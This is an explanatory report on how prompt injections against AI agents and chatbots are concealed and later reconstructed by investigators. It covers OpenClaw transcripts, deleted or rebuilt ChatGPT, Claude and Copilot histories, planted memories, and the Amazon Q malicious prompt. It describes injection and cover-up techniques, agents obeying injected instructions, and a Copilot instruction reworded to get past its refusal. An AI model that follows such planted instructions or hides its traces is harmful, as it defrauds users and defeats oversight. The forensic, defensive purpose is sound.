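# Deleted prompt injections and incomplete logs: how attacks on AI agents are concealed, reconstructed and recorded

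## What AI agents read, and which records they leave

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can send an email, run code or make a payment. To do useful work, an agent has to read messages, web pages, files and search results. Some of this text comes from people the agent's owner has no reason to trust, and an attacker can place an instruction in it for the agent to follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker who can write to a channel can often delete from it too, which allows them to remove the instruction after the agent has read it. Whether an investigator can still work out what happened depends on which other copies exist, who keeps them and how much each one contains.

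### Models, harnesses and prompt injection

On its own, a language model only takes in text and returns text. Ordinary software around the model, which developers call the harness, carries out actions such as opening a mailbox or making a payment. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The harnesses range from about 100 lines of code to around a million, but all run the same loop. The harness assembles some text and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. This repeats until the model finishes or the harness stops it.

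A model's context is the text it receives for one call, including standing instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and tool results. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness, the program that supplies this context, controls what goes into it, which tools the model may call and where the agent's state is stored. This matters to an investigator because the harness usually also records what the model received.

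Prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model in the same context, and the model can mistake one for the other. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, date the first academic treatment to 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro described users typing text that hijacked an application. A year later, Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the attacker plants the instruction in content that the model will retrieve. Indirect injection is the greater worry with agents because the attacker only needs access to something the agent reads.

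An AI agent may obey a direct request from an unverified stranger in a shared chat channel, without any further trickery. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people talk to through ordinary messaging apps, on a real virtual machine with live test accounts for WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail. They tried 169 attacks with five models. Overall success ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% depending on the model, but instructions posted in group chats succeeded with every model. Only 15 of the 169 attacks used group chat, and all ran in a single deployment with models from the first half of 2026, so the result shows that such attacks can work but is a poor guide to how often they do in general.

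### From a message to a bank transfer

Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent that reads a shared channel in its messaging service. At 10:02 an intruder using a colleague's account posts an instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The agent reads it at 10:03 and makes the change at 10:04. At 10:06 the intruder deletes the message, so the channel looks much as it did before the attack. The company's next payment to that supplier will go to the intruder.

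The messaging service has the first copy of the message, which it needs for display, and the harness makes another when it picks the message up. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, compared images of OpenClaw's disk before and after each action and found a session transcript on the agent's machine with the full text and time of every incoming message. For Telegram messages, the transcript can also hold the sender's name and user number and the platform's message number, so an investigator could match the local copy to a message that is no longer in the chat.

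Next the harness adds the message to the context and sends the context to the model. Unless the company runs the model itself, the context goes to an outside provider, sometimes through a relay, a service the user has chosen to pass traffic between agent and provider. The relay can read that traffic, and both it and the provider may keep copies. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, note that outside hosts may log requests and responses, and that providers typically retain usage and billing records. Those records may be the only evidence when an investigator can't get access to the model. A billing record alone, though, would show that a call was made at 10:03 but none of its text.

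The model outputs a tool call to update the supplier's bank details, and the harness carries it out. OpenClaw's transcript records such a call and its arguments in one entry and the result in a second, linked by a shared identifier. The accounting system may well keep its own log.

The agent's memory is easy to overlook. OpenClaw keeps daily notes in plain text files, and the agent is instructed to read the two most recent at the start of a session. If the purchasing agent noted that the supplier had new bank details, the note would survive the deletion at 10:06 and could affect what the agent does the next day. The note might not say where the claim came from.

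An investigator cannot count on finding all of these records. Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical requests under fixed conditions and got different traces. A request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a file of standing tasks. OpenClaw also writes separate runtime logs, but its clean-up routine deletes any more than 24 hours old. It does not store the exact context the model received, which investigators would most like to have. They have to rebuild it from the transcript, the memory files and the configuration, and the files may have changed since the run. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what an incident report about an agent should contain. They warn that manipulated context may exist only before or during the agent's run, and they want operators to store the full context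 in a tamper-proof format.

### Chat history, transcript and audit log

People tend to use "the logs" to mean any of three things. The chat history is the conversation as a user interface or messaging service displays it now. The transcript is the harness's own record of messages, tool calls and results. An audit log is a record of events that an organisation keeps for security or compliance. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as "a chronological record of system activities".

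The chat history and the transcript can differ even when nobody has deleted anything. With some models, OpenClaw sends the user only the text the model has marked as final, so the reasoning and tool calls appear in the transcript but not in the chat.

An audit log can record many events without recording any message text. According to Slack's *Audit Logs API* documentation, the API provides a view of users' actions but does not enable monitoring of message content. Slack labels actions that its built-in assistant, Slackbot, took on a user's behalf. These labels help investigators distinguish Slackbot's actions from the user's own, but they do not show what Slackbot had read.

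Some services can keep deleted messages after they disappear from the chat history, if the customer has requested it beforehand. *Use Discovery and Audit Logs APIs*, a training page from Slack's parent company, Salesforce, explains that Slack tracks edits and deletions for legal discovery only after the customer has enabled the retention policy. A company that enables the policy after an incident therefore can't use it to recover messages deleted during that incident.

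If the purchasing agent's harness saves a full transcript, and a deletion in the channel does not affect anyone else's copy, the records contain the following.

| Record | At 10:05 | At 10:07 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history in the channel | The instruction, under the colleague's name | No instruction |
| Messaging service's retained copy | The instruction | The instruction, if the company had enabled retention of deletions |
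| Messaging service's audit log | Account activity, no message text | Account activity, no message text |
| Harness transcript | The instruction as read at 10:03; the tool call and result from 10:04 | Unchanged |
| Relay, if there is one | Whatever it keeps of the traffic, possibly all of it | Unchanged |
| Model provider | Usage and billing records, perhaps the request and reply | Unchanged |
| Agent's memory | A note of the new details, if the agent wrote one | Unchanged |
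| Accounting system's log | A change of bank details by the agent's account at 10:04 | Unchanged |

The deletion affects only the messaging service. But a finance team would look first at the channel and the accounting system, and at 10:07 those two records make it look as if the agent malfunctioned and changed a supplier's bank details for no reason. The session transcript would correct that impression, unless the intruder has also reached the agent's machine. For that case, Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the transcript with OpenClaw's runtime logs, because a tool call that appears only in the logs can be a sign that someone has tampered with the transcript. The check has to be made quickly because the logs last 24 hours.

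### Four forms of anti-forensics

Investigators called this kind of interference anti-forensics long before there were AI agents. Harris (2006) defined it as "any attempts to compromise the availability or usefulness of evidence" to the forensic process. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 123 publications on the subject, credit Peron and Legary with an early division into four forms in 2005: destroying evidence, hiding it, manipulating it and preventing its creation. Harris's similar list uses "counterfeiting" for manipulation and "eliminating sources" for prevention. A longer version of his definition, quoted in *Android Anti-forensics* (2014), explicitly includes attempts "to prevent evidence from existing". "Forging" is a convenient word for manipulating evidence if it covers both inventing a record and altering a genuine one.

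Breitinger and colleagues note that the review's literature search, which ended in July 2024, found no work on anti-forensics aimed at AI. All four forms apply fairly easily to agents.

The deletion at 10:06 is destruction, and so is wiping a chatbot's conversation list. MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems covers such wiping under *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*.

An attacker who hides evidence leaves it in place and relies on people not seeing it. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of white text on a white page, which a human examiner misses but a model reads because it works from the extracted text. If the intruder had hidden the new bank details in an invoice this way, the company could have kept the invoice on file for years, and everyone who opened it would have seen an ordinary invoice.

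The intruder could also forge the 10:06 message instead of deleting it, by changing it to a remark about lunch. This may conceal more than a deletion because it leaves no gap. A forgery can also be in place before the agent acts. One technique that Zhao and colleagues tested fabricates a trail of approvals so that an unauthorised action seems to have been cleared. It is meant to fool the agent, but the harness may copy the false approvals into the transcript, where they can also fool an investigator.

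An attacker can also act earlier, by preventing records from being written. In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for keeping evidence about groups of agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) consider an adversary who controls part of the logging system and can leave entries out. An intruder who had stopped the harness from saving transcripts before 10:02 would have had one fewer record to clean up, and an investigator could not recover from that machine's transcript what the harness never wrote.

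Schneider and colleagues stress that a method counts as anti-forensic only when somebody uses it for that purpose. OpenClaw's routine deletion of day-old logs therefore doesn't qualify, although an investigator who arrives on the third day loses the same records as if someone had deleted them to hide evidence.

### Three questions to ask of any record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides the audit of an agent into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. To assess a single record, it is enough to ask whether it captured the event, whether anyone could have changed it since, and whether it shows why the agent acted.

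A log can record an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues describe an audit log that notes a call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. They therefore measure separately how many of the relevant actions are logged and how many of the necessary fields are present for each one. If the accounting system's log reads "supplier record updated, 10:04" but gives neither the old account number nor the new one, the update counts as logged but fails the second measure.

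The same paper ranks records by how well they resist later changes. Records that anyone with access can silently rewrite rank lowest, followed by append-only logs, hash chains, which link entries by short fingerprints of their contents, and entries with digital signatures that an outsider can check. Sardianos and colleagues stress that a proof of integrity shows only that nobody altered the entries present, while the pressing question may be which entries are missing. A transcript could pass every check even if the harness never wrote the 10:03 message into it. They also object that existing designs assume an honest recorder, although the agents under suspicion produce the record themselves. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise expect that a compromised agent may manipulate its logs to hide what it did.

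Why an agent acted is the hardest question to answer, and a complete list of its actions may not be enough. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. In one run, the agent opened a bill and then sent money to the account number printed on it. Its stored explanation cited the source as "in-3". A reader could correctly guess that "in-3" meant the bill, but the evidence did not establish this until the researchers supplied a table matching labels to records. Even then, the table shows only which input the agent cited, and the agent's own explanation cannot establish what actually caused it to send the money.

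Staeves and colleagues explain that nobody can attribute a malicious action by an AI system to a person without linking the action to whatever prompted it. In the purchasing case, the accounting log traces the change only as far as the agent. The transcript also shows a message under a colleague's name one minute before the change. If the agent had also read an email about the supplier's new bank details at 10:01, the order of events would no longer be enough to identify what prompted the change, and the investigator would have to compare the account numbers in the email and the message with the one the agent entered.

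## Deleting and overwriting messages in a chatbot's history

The purchasing agent's harness kept its own transcript, which still contained the instruction after the intruder deleted it from the channel. A person who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly may have no second copy. The provider stores the conversation on its servers and the application displays it, so an intruder who can act as the user can change the only version the user sees.

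To do this, the intruder needs access to the user's session, the signed-in state that saves people from entering a password for every request. They can then read old conversations and send or delete messages, and the service will attribute these actions to the user. According to MITRE's attack catalogue, *ATLAS* (2020), a stolen session may also get past some multi-factor authentication, because the user has already completed the check.

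### Deleting, replacing and rebuilding

*AIKatz* (Kupchik, 2025), a study for the company Lumia Security, examined the desktop applications for ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. It assumes that an attacker has already infected the user's computer, and shows that the attacker can then take over the session.

Deleting a conversation removes it from the user's list. Users might notice that one of their own conversations is missing, but they have no reason to look for one that the attacker started and deleted in the background. An attacker might also lead the user to delete a conversation. Kupchik points out that an attacker can fill it with junk until it stops working, and that people usually respond to such errors by deleting the conversation and starting again. This would destroy the evidence, and the user would probably blame a bug.

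Replacing a message changes its text but leaves the conversation in the list. Kupchik calls this overwriting, though in ChatGPT the old text can remain available after the change.

Rebuilding a conversation is probably the hardest change to spot. Kupchik describes waiting until the user has closed the application, deleting the conversation that the attacker tampered with, and creating another from the user's original messages. The study includes no demonstration of this. If it works as described, the new conversation contains all the user's messages in the right order and none of the attacker's. But the model has to answer every message again, and its new replies may differ from the ones the user read.

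Suppose an employee asks a chatbot whether a supplier's new bank details look genuine. A message the attacker has added makes the chatbot say yes, and the employee approves the payment. In the rebuilt conversation, the chatbot might advise phoning the supplier first, and the employee would appear to have ignored a warning they never received.

| Change to the history | What the user sees afterwards | What may remain |
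|---|---|---|
| Deleting a conversation | Nothing | Any copy the provider retains; memories created during the conversation |
| Replacing a message | The same conversation with different text at one point | The earlier text, as an alternative version |
| Rebuilding a conversation | The user's messages with newly generated replies | A creation time later than the events; any copy the user made of the original replies |

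### Why an open application may not show an added message

According to Kupchik, most of the desktop applications fetch a conversation's messages only once, when they load it. If an attacker sends a message from elsewhere while the user has the conversation open, it is added to the provider's copy but does not appear on the user's screen until the user reloads the application, so the attacker has until then to remove it.

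In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the model acted on the added message, which the user could not see. Kupchik published a screenshot in which an added instruction made Copilot give the opposite of whatever the user asked for. When asked for the capital of France, Copilot answered London and mentioned that an external instruction had compelled it to. Few users would overlook such a reply, so the screenshot is better evidence that the message took effect than that such an attack would go unnoticed.

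Kupchik also had to reword the instruction before Copilot would follow it, because Microsoft had built the chatbot for business use and it ended conversations that it classed as out of place. Users might well become suspicious if their conversations suddenly ended, and an investigator could ask them whether that had happened.

### Histories with more than one branch

In ChatGPT and Claude, each new message includes a reference to the previous one. Kupchik hypothesises from this that the providers store a conversation as a tree, in which several messages can follow the same earlier one, and that the application displays the branch with the latest message.

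Suppose a user asks about a supplier, gets a reply, and then asks for the supplier's address. An attacker then sends a different follow-up to the same reply. The conversation now has two continuations, and the application displays the attacker's because it is newer. The question about the address disappears from view, along with everything after it, but the provider may still have a copy. Kupchik shows this in ChatGPT, where the only noticeable sign of the change was a small control beside the replaced message that let the user switch between versions.

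The control proves that ChatGPT kept the earlier version for at least a while, but not that the provider stores a tree internally or that old branches last as long as the conversation. A second branch does not prove an attack either, since users create branches whenever they edit their own messages.

This design also makes it hard to influence a conversation that the user has open. The user's application has no record of the added message, so it attaches the user's next message to the last one it does have. The attacker's message ends up on a side branch, where it no longer affects the replies. Kupchik calls this kind of injection "nigh impossible" in ChatGPT and Claude, and suspects that the protection is unintentional. A failed attempt may also help investigators by leaving a branch that contains a message the user never wrote.

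There is less published evidence for Claude than for the other two products. Kupchik reports that Claude has the same references between messages and the same memory feature as ChatGPT, but labels none of the published screenshots as a Claude conversation. MITRE records the study as a demonstration on all three products.

### Memories that outlast the message

An attacker can get around the branching problem by using the chatbot's memory, a store of facts and preferences that carries over from one conversation to the next. According to MITRE's *Thread* entry, a malicious instruction inside a conversation lasts for the rest of that conversation, possibly over several sessions. An instruction in memory can also affect future conversations. MITRE's *Memory* entry describes the store as a user-specific database that ordinary conversation can change, so one message is enough to create a memory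 that no longer depends on that message.

Kupchik demonstrates this with three screenshots, which show a user's conversation, the same conversation with an added message that creates a memory, and the conversation with the user's original wording restored. The user would probably notice nothing, but the memory remains. If the tree hypothesis is right, there should now be three versions of the message at that point: the user's, the attacker's, and the attacker's copy of the user's. An investigator who found two identical messages with a different one between them would have good reason to suspect a cover-up, because people seldom edit a message and then restore its exact wording.

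A user who knows where to look can see a planted memory. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot displays memory as a list of saved facts, and warns that an assistant treats injected entries as the user's legitimate preferences. A false entry about a supplier's bank details could therefore look like something the user had asked the assistant to remember, especially once the message that created it is gone.

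### A browser extension that deleted its own chat

An attacker can delete a chatbot conversation without infecting the whole computer, by using a browser extension, a small program that adds features to a browser. *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks*, from the browser security company LayerX, describes a test extension that acted on commands from outside. It opened ChatGPT in a background tab, asked it a question, sent the answer to an external log and then deleted the chat, so users who checked their history afterwards would have found no trace of it.

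The extension deleted a conversation that the user never knew about, so the user had no altered text to notice and no reason to look for a missing conversation. The extension also ran inside the user's browser, and its activity would probably have looked to the provider like the user's.

LayerX also demonstrated an extension that used Google's Gemini assistant to retrieve a user's confidential files, but it doesn't report that this extension deleted any history. The company argues that practically every organisation is exposed, because 99% of business users have at least one extension installed. That figure is an upper limit on who could be affected, since most extensions are presumably harmless. LayerX's claim that any extension can do this "without any special permissions" is a little too broad, because by its own account the extension must be able to run scripts in the chatbot's page.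 Still, LayerX's work shows that an attacker can delete a chat without stealing a password or taking over the machine.

### OpenClaw's exposed control interfaces

In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, found hundreds of control interfaces for OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, open to the internet. Owners use these web pages to manage their agents. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes O'Reilly as saying that, of the interfaces checked by hand, eight had no authentication and allowed anyone to run commands. The others had varying levels of protection.

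O'Reilly read stored credentials, gave instructions to agents and in at least one case gained full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran. In its record of the case, MITRE describes changing the chat history only as something O'Reilly could have done, and suggests that the exposed keys for Anthropic's models would have made it possible. That explanation is doubtful, because a model provider's key lets its holder make calls to a model, whereas Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps its transcripts on the agent's own machine. Control of that machine would be a more plausible route.

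O'Reilly, quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), says an intruder could also filter out messages or modify replies before the owner sees them. This would change the display but not necessarily the transcript. If the transcript is unchanged, an investigator could detect the attack by comparing what the owner saw with the file on disk. An intruder with full control of the machine could alter that file too, whereas someone with a stolen ChatGPT session could not alter the provider's internal records.

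Some evidence suggests that real attackers are interested in these histories. Pillar Security's *Caught in the Wild* reports that attackers tried to retrieve conversation history from a decoy server. This is not evidence that anyone has deleted or changed an OpenClaw history.

### MITRE's entry and its missing mitigations

MITRE catalogues this under AML.T0092, *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*. The entry covers deleting or editing messages and creating new conversations to hide an attack. MITRE added it in October 2025 and classes it as defence evasion, or avoiding detection.

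Its maturity rating is "Demonstrated", which means shown in research or controlled environments, according to insidejob's *Thread*, a page on a third-party site that reproduces the catalogue. MITRE links two cases to the technique, AIKatz and the exposed OpenClaw interfaces. Both are exercises by researchers, and nobody altered a history in the OpenClaw case. AIKatz is therefore the entry's main evidence, and the entry doesn't indicate how often attackers use the technique in practice.

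Release 2026.07 of the catalogue contains 37 mitigations. MITRE links none of them to AML.T0092, though at least two look relevant. "Memory Hardening" explicitly covers stored chat history and recommends keeping earlier versions known to be good, but MITRE links it only to attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory or context. "AI Telemetry Logging" recommends recording a model's inputs and outputs, and MITRE lists it as a mitigation for prompt injection but not for covering up the injection. A log stored where the user's session could not reach it would preserve an added message even after the message was deleted from the history.

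The technique's entry in D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, is also incomplete. D3FEND connects attacks to defences through digital objects such as files and accounts, but MITRE has not yet linked this technique to any and invites contributions. A security team that looks up the technique there will find no recommended defences, although some exist.

### An attacker who is already inside

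Lumia reported its findings to all three vendors, and none treated them as a vulnerability to fix. Microsoft answered that the attack takes place within a single user's logon session and so crosses no security boundary (a line that a system is supposed to defend, such as the one between two users' accounts). Anthropic's outside reviewer closed the report because the attack was local. OpenAI showed some interest at first but then concluded that the problem might lie in Windows' architecture and was best reported to Microsoft. Anthropic gave a similar answer to the security company Pentera in a separate case. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic stressed that the attack required an already compromised account and pointed to its existing controls on sessions and sign-in.

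When it comes to prevention, the vendors reasonably argue that an infected computer is a bigger problem than a chat application can solve. Malicious software running under the user's account may also be able to read the screen or type into the chat window, so a better-protected session would not necessarily keep it out of the conversation. Kupchik offers a partial defence, which tightens the permissions on the application's processes, and shows it working with ChatGPT. Kupchik also found a way across the boundary between users through a flaw in a component of Intel's graphics software that Claude's application tries to load. Intel had known about the flaw since December 2023. But neither point really overturns the vendors' argument.

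The argument does not address the loss of evidence. Organisations send important logs to another machine partly because an intruder on a laptop can delete the laptop's files. A chatbot's history is already on another machine, but an intruder can erase it through the user's session. The vendors could decline to defend against software on an infected computer and still record additions, replacements and deletions somewhere that the session cannot change. An organisation could use such a record to learn that an attack had taken place, although the record would not prevent one.

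Keeping more records intrudes on users, who often have good reasons for wanting a deleted conversation to be gone. A provider could keep only the time and type of each change, which would intrude less but would not preserve the attacker's words. In the case of the employee and the supplier, these limited records would show that someone had deleted the original conversation and created another after the payment, but not what the chatbot had told the employee.

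Even a complete record of changes would not reveal an attacker who only reads conversations. Kupchik considers this the stealthiest use of a stolen session because it leaves the conversation unchanged. The study opens with a fictional company whose confidential documents turn up on the dark web, although investigators find little network activity on the infected laptop. The attacker had copied the documents from an employee's ChatGPT conversations. To discover that, the company would need a record of who had opened the conversations.

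### What may survive

An application that is still open may be the best evidence available and the easiest to lose. If it fetched the conversation only once, it should still display the replies the user received, even after the attacker has deleted or overwritten messages in the provider's copy. An investigator should capture the screen before anyone reloads or closes the application, then reload it and compare the two versions. Reloading may also reveal a message that the attacker added and has not yet removed.

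If an application lets users switch between versions of a message, investigators should check the alternate branches. They can ask the user who wrote each version. They should also read the replies on each branch, because a reply confirming that the chatbot has saved a memory could reveal an instruction the user never gave.

Memory entries can remain after the entire conversation that produced them is deleted. People tend to delete a false entry when they find it, so the investigator should first copy it, along with any date the service provides. MITRE recommends keeping a record of where each entry came from. Without that record, the entry proves that the memory contains a false statement but not who put it there.

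The provider's timestamps can help with all of these. A message sent while the user was in a meeting is worth checking, as is a conversation created after the decision it supposedly informed. The timestamps are useful only if the provider's server sets them, and an attacker who works while the user is active will leave times that look normal. The provider may also keep deleted conversations for a period that depends on the service and the contract.

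Sign-in records may not show an attacker who takes over an existing session, because the attacker does not need to sign in again. The last entry may be the user's own. Records of how the session was used are more informative, particularly if it was active from an unfamiliar IP address, and MITRE recommends monitoring for such unusual activity. But if the attacker works from the user's own computer, or through an extension in the user's browser as in LayerX's demonstration, the address will be the usual one, and the investigator would have to look for traces of the malicious software on the computer.

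## Messages and pages removed at the source after an agent has read them

Authors can usually edit or delete their web pages, shared-channel messages and posts on code-hosting sites at any time, whereas an intruder needs the user's session to change a chatbot's history. An agent may read a message within a minute, but an investigation may not start for weeks. How much of the original text an investigator can recover depends on what the harness stored when the agent read it and what the service keeps after an edit or deletion.

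### References, fingerprints and full copies

A harness uses the least storage when it keeps only a reference to what the agent read, such as a link or a message number. If the purchasing agent's harness had kept only the number of the 10:02 message, an investigator would know that the agent had read something in the channel, but would have found nothing at that number after 10:06.

An edit can be more misleading than a deletion, because the reference still works but leads to different text. Such edits also happen without an attacker. In July 2025 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published a bulletin about a compromised coding tool. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* quotes a version in which AWS said it had found the malicious change through "a deeper forensic analysis". That phrase does not appear in the version last updated on 25 July, *Security Update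 for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). AWSInsider also gives the date as 19 July, whereas the bulletin now gives 23 July. If an agent had read the earlier version and stored only the link, an investigator who followed that link would find wording the agent never received.

A harness can also store a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. In the same bulletin's example, AWS withdrew the affected release, version 1.84.0, but published its hash, so anyone who still has the file can check that it is the withdrawn release. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, so someone without a copy learns nothing from it. Because the match must be exact, a harness that converts a web page to plain text before passing it to the model should hash the plain text. A hash of the original page would not confirm what the model received.

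If a message or page has been removed at the source and nobody else kept it, only a full copy shows its text. A full copy takes more storage and exposes more private information, and someone who controls the harness could still alter it. A hash stored elsewhere when the copy was made would reveal the alteration.

### What six services keep

If the harness stored only a reference, the investigator has to ask the service for the text. Services vary a lot in whether they can still supply text that has been removed, and this often depends on a setting that someone had to choose before the incident.

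| Service and change | What remains | Who can see it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack: message edited or deleted | The earlier text, if Slack was tracking changes | People with access to legal discovery tools | A retention policy enabled beforehand; an enterprise plan for the discovery interface |
| Microsoft Teams: message edited or deleted | The original text, in a hidden mailbox folder | Compliance staff with search rights | A retention policy or legal hold; otherwise the copy usually lasts only days |
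| Telegram: message edited or deleted | The earlier text for 48 hours, in a group's log of recent actions | Group administrators | The type of chat; private chats have no such log |
| Discord: message edited or deleted | No earlier text; for 45 days, a note that a moderator deleted someone else's message | Members allowed to view the server's audit log | Who deleted it; the log omits people deleting their own messages |
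| Email: sender deletes the sent copy | Normally the recipient's copy | The recipient and mail administrators | Whether the sender can recall mail, which some systems allow within one organisation |
| Email: message deleted from the recipient's mailbox | In Microsoft's Exchange Online, a recoverable copy for 14 days by default | The recipient and mail administrators | The provider, and any retention policy or legal hold |
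| GitHub: comment edited | Earlier versions, unless someone deletes their text; the editor's name and the time stay | Anyone who can read the repository | Whether the author or someone with write access has deleted a version |
| GitHub: issue deleted | The name of the person who deleted it and the time | Administrators and owners | In an organisation, an owner must first allow deletion |
| GitHub: commit removed from a branch | Often the whole commit | Anyone who has its identifier and can read the repository | Whether GitHub has purged it |

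The entries for Teams, Telegram, Discord and email describe the rules as of 2025. Services often change these rules, so an investigator should check the current ones.

If an intruder deletes a message in a Telegram group, the group's administrators have two days to find it. On Discord, an intruder who deletes a message from the account that posted it leaves no text and no entry in the audit log. Email is probably the safest of these channels for the defender, because the organisation that receives a message has its own copy. An attacker who has broken into the recipient's mailbox can delete that copy, but the mail system may keep it for a while.

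GitHub, where developers store and discuss code, lets people delete the text of a comment's earlier versions but not the record of who edited it and when, according to its page *Tracking changes in a comment*. An issue is a bug report or request that people can comment on, and the person who opened it usually can't delete it. GitHub's *Deleting an issue* reserves deletion for owners and administrators, and organisations have the feature switched off by default, according to *Allowing people to delete issues in your organization*. Collaborators get no notice of a deletion, and the old link shows only that the page can't be found, but GitHub's programming interface does show that the issue was deleted.

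GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* describes a log of the past 180 days that only the organisation's owners can open. It includes deleted issues. Records of Git events, such as pushing new code to the repository, are kept for seven days.

### Why removed code is often still there

A commit is a saved set of changes to a repository. Its identifier is a hash calculated from its contents, so an investigator can use it both to request the commit and to check that nobody has altered the copy they receive.

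Branches and tags are names that point to commits, so deleting one removes the name but not the commit. A developer can also use a Git force push to point a branch to a different line of commits, which removes the old commits from the branch's history. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that these commits may still be accessible in other people's copies, through pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project), and directly through their identifiers.

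GitHub wrote that warning for people who had published a password by mistake, but it is also useful to investigators. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, the security researcher Sharon Brizinov says that GitHub keeps such commits "from what we can tell, forever". This describes observed behaviour, not a promise from GitHub, which can permanently purge a commit. GitHub explains that on servers organisations run themselves, an administrator has to remove every reference to the commit, including those in pull requests and forks (copies of a repository that others have made on the site), before the clean-up can delete it.

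An investigator needs the identifier to use any of this, and it may no longer appear on any visible page. Outside records of GitHub's activity can supply it, as they did in July 2025.

### The Amazon Q compromise

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant. In July 2025 an attacker inserted a malicious prompt into its extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. According to AWSInsider, the prompt told the assistant to delete the user's local files and cloud resources. AWS shipped the prompt to customers in version 1.84.0 of the extension.

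Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, pieced together much of what happened from public records. The main one was GH Archive, an independent project that saves GitHub's public activity feed. The timeline in Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* gives these times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | The account lkmanka58 opens an issue calling Amazon Q deceptive |
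| 13 July, 19:41 | An AWS automation account creates a tag called "stability" |
| 13 July, 20:10 | lkmanka58 commits the malicious prompt in a backup file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | lkmanka58 commits a change to the main branch that fetches the backup file through the tag when AWS builds a release |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | A pull request with three reviewers removes the change from the main branch |
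| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 |

The main branch contained code that fetched a file, but it never contained the prompt in that file. The tag connected the code to the file, and somebody later deleted the tag. Bargury could still read the prompt because GH Archive had kept the commit's identifier, and GitHub still supplied the commit to anyone who requested it by that identifier.

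The record of the tag's creation has no commit identifier, probably because GitHub does not list one among the fields in such records. Its absence is therefore probably not a sign of an empty tag or a force push, the two explanations Bargury considered. If the prompt's commit time is correct, the tag was created 29 minutes before the prompt and could not have pointed to it at first, so somebody must have moved or recreated the tag before the release. That time could be wrong, because the person making a commit can set it.

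How the attacker got in is harder to trace. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the attack began with a pull request sent from "a random account" in late June. Bargury searched GH Archive for activity by lkmanka58 in the extension's repository that month and found none, but the attacker may have used another account or repository. In a second bulletin, AWS (2025) confirmed that the attacker had extracted an access token, a credential used by software, from an automated build. The token covered two repositories, the extension's and one for AWS's .NET developer tools, and Bargury's published search covers only the first.

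The bulletin advised other customers to check their Git logs for unusual activity by the same kind of credential. This was sound advice but hard to follow, because GitHub's audit log keeps Git events for only seven days. An organisation that opened the log on 25 July would have seen events back to 18 July, five days after the malicious commits in AWS's own repository. Older commits would still have been in the project's history, but a commit records an author name chosen by the person making it, not the credential used to push it.

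### Who removed what

It would be easy to assume that the attacker deleted whatever is missing. The available evidence points at least as much to the defenders.

| What disappeared | Who removed it |
|---|---|
| The malicious change in the main branch | AWS, which says it removed the code |
| Version 1.84.0 | AWS withdrew it from distribution, though installed copies remained |
| The issue opened on 13 July | Not confirmed; Bargury says AWS had GitHub delete issues |
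| The "stability" tag | Unknown |
| Pull requests and other activity by the attacker | Not confirmed; The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting them |
| The account lkmanka58 and its repositories | Unknown; the account's owner or GitHub could have done it |

The two claims about AWS come from The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*. AWS mentions neither in its bulletins. GitHub's rules offer some support for Bargury's claim, because a person with ordinary write access cannot delete an issue. The stolen token would have been enough to delete the issue only if it had administrative rights, and AWS has said that the token's permissions were too broad without saying what they were. AWS's audit log should have recorded who deleted the issue, but under the 180-day limit that entry would have expired in January 2026 unless AWS had exported it.

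AWS had reasonable grounds to take some of this down, since others could reuse a public copy of a destructive prompt, and the attacker's issues were abusive. But outsiders could no longer check AWS's account, and The Stack quotes Bargury as saying that the most important evidence, the pull requests that exposed the token, had still not surfaced. AWS could have kept private copies, and may have done so. *The Forensic Trail On GitHub*, a conference talk by Rami McCarthy and Amitai Cohen of the security company Wiz (2025), lists deletion by attackers and deletion by defenders as separate problems and describes both as common.

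Bargury was also lucky with the timing. GH Archive showed three pushes to one of lkmanka58's repositories, and Bargury read the code there the day before the account and its repositories disappeared. Afterward the archive still showed the pushes, but Bargury could no longer open the code.

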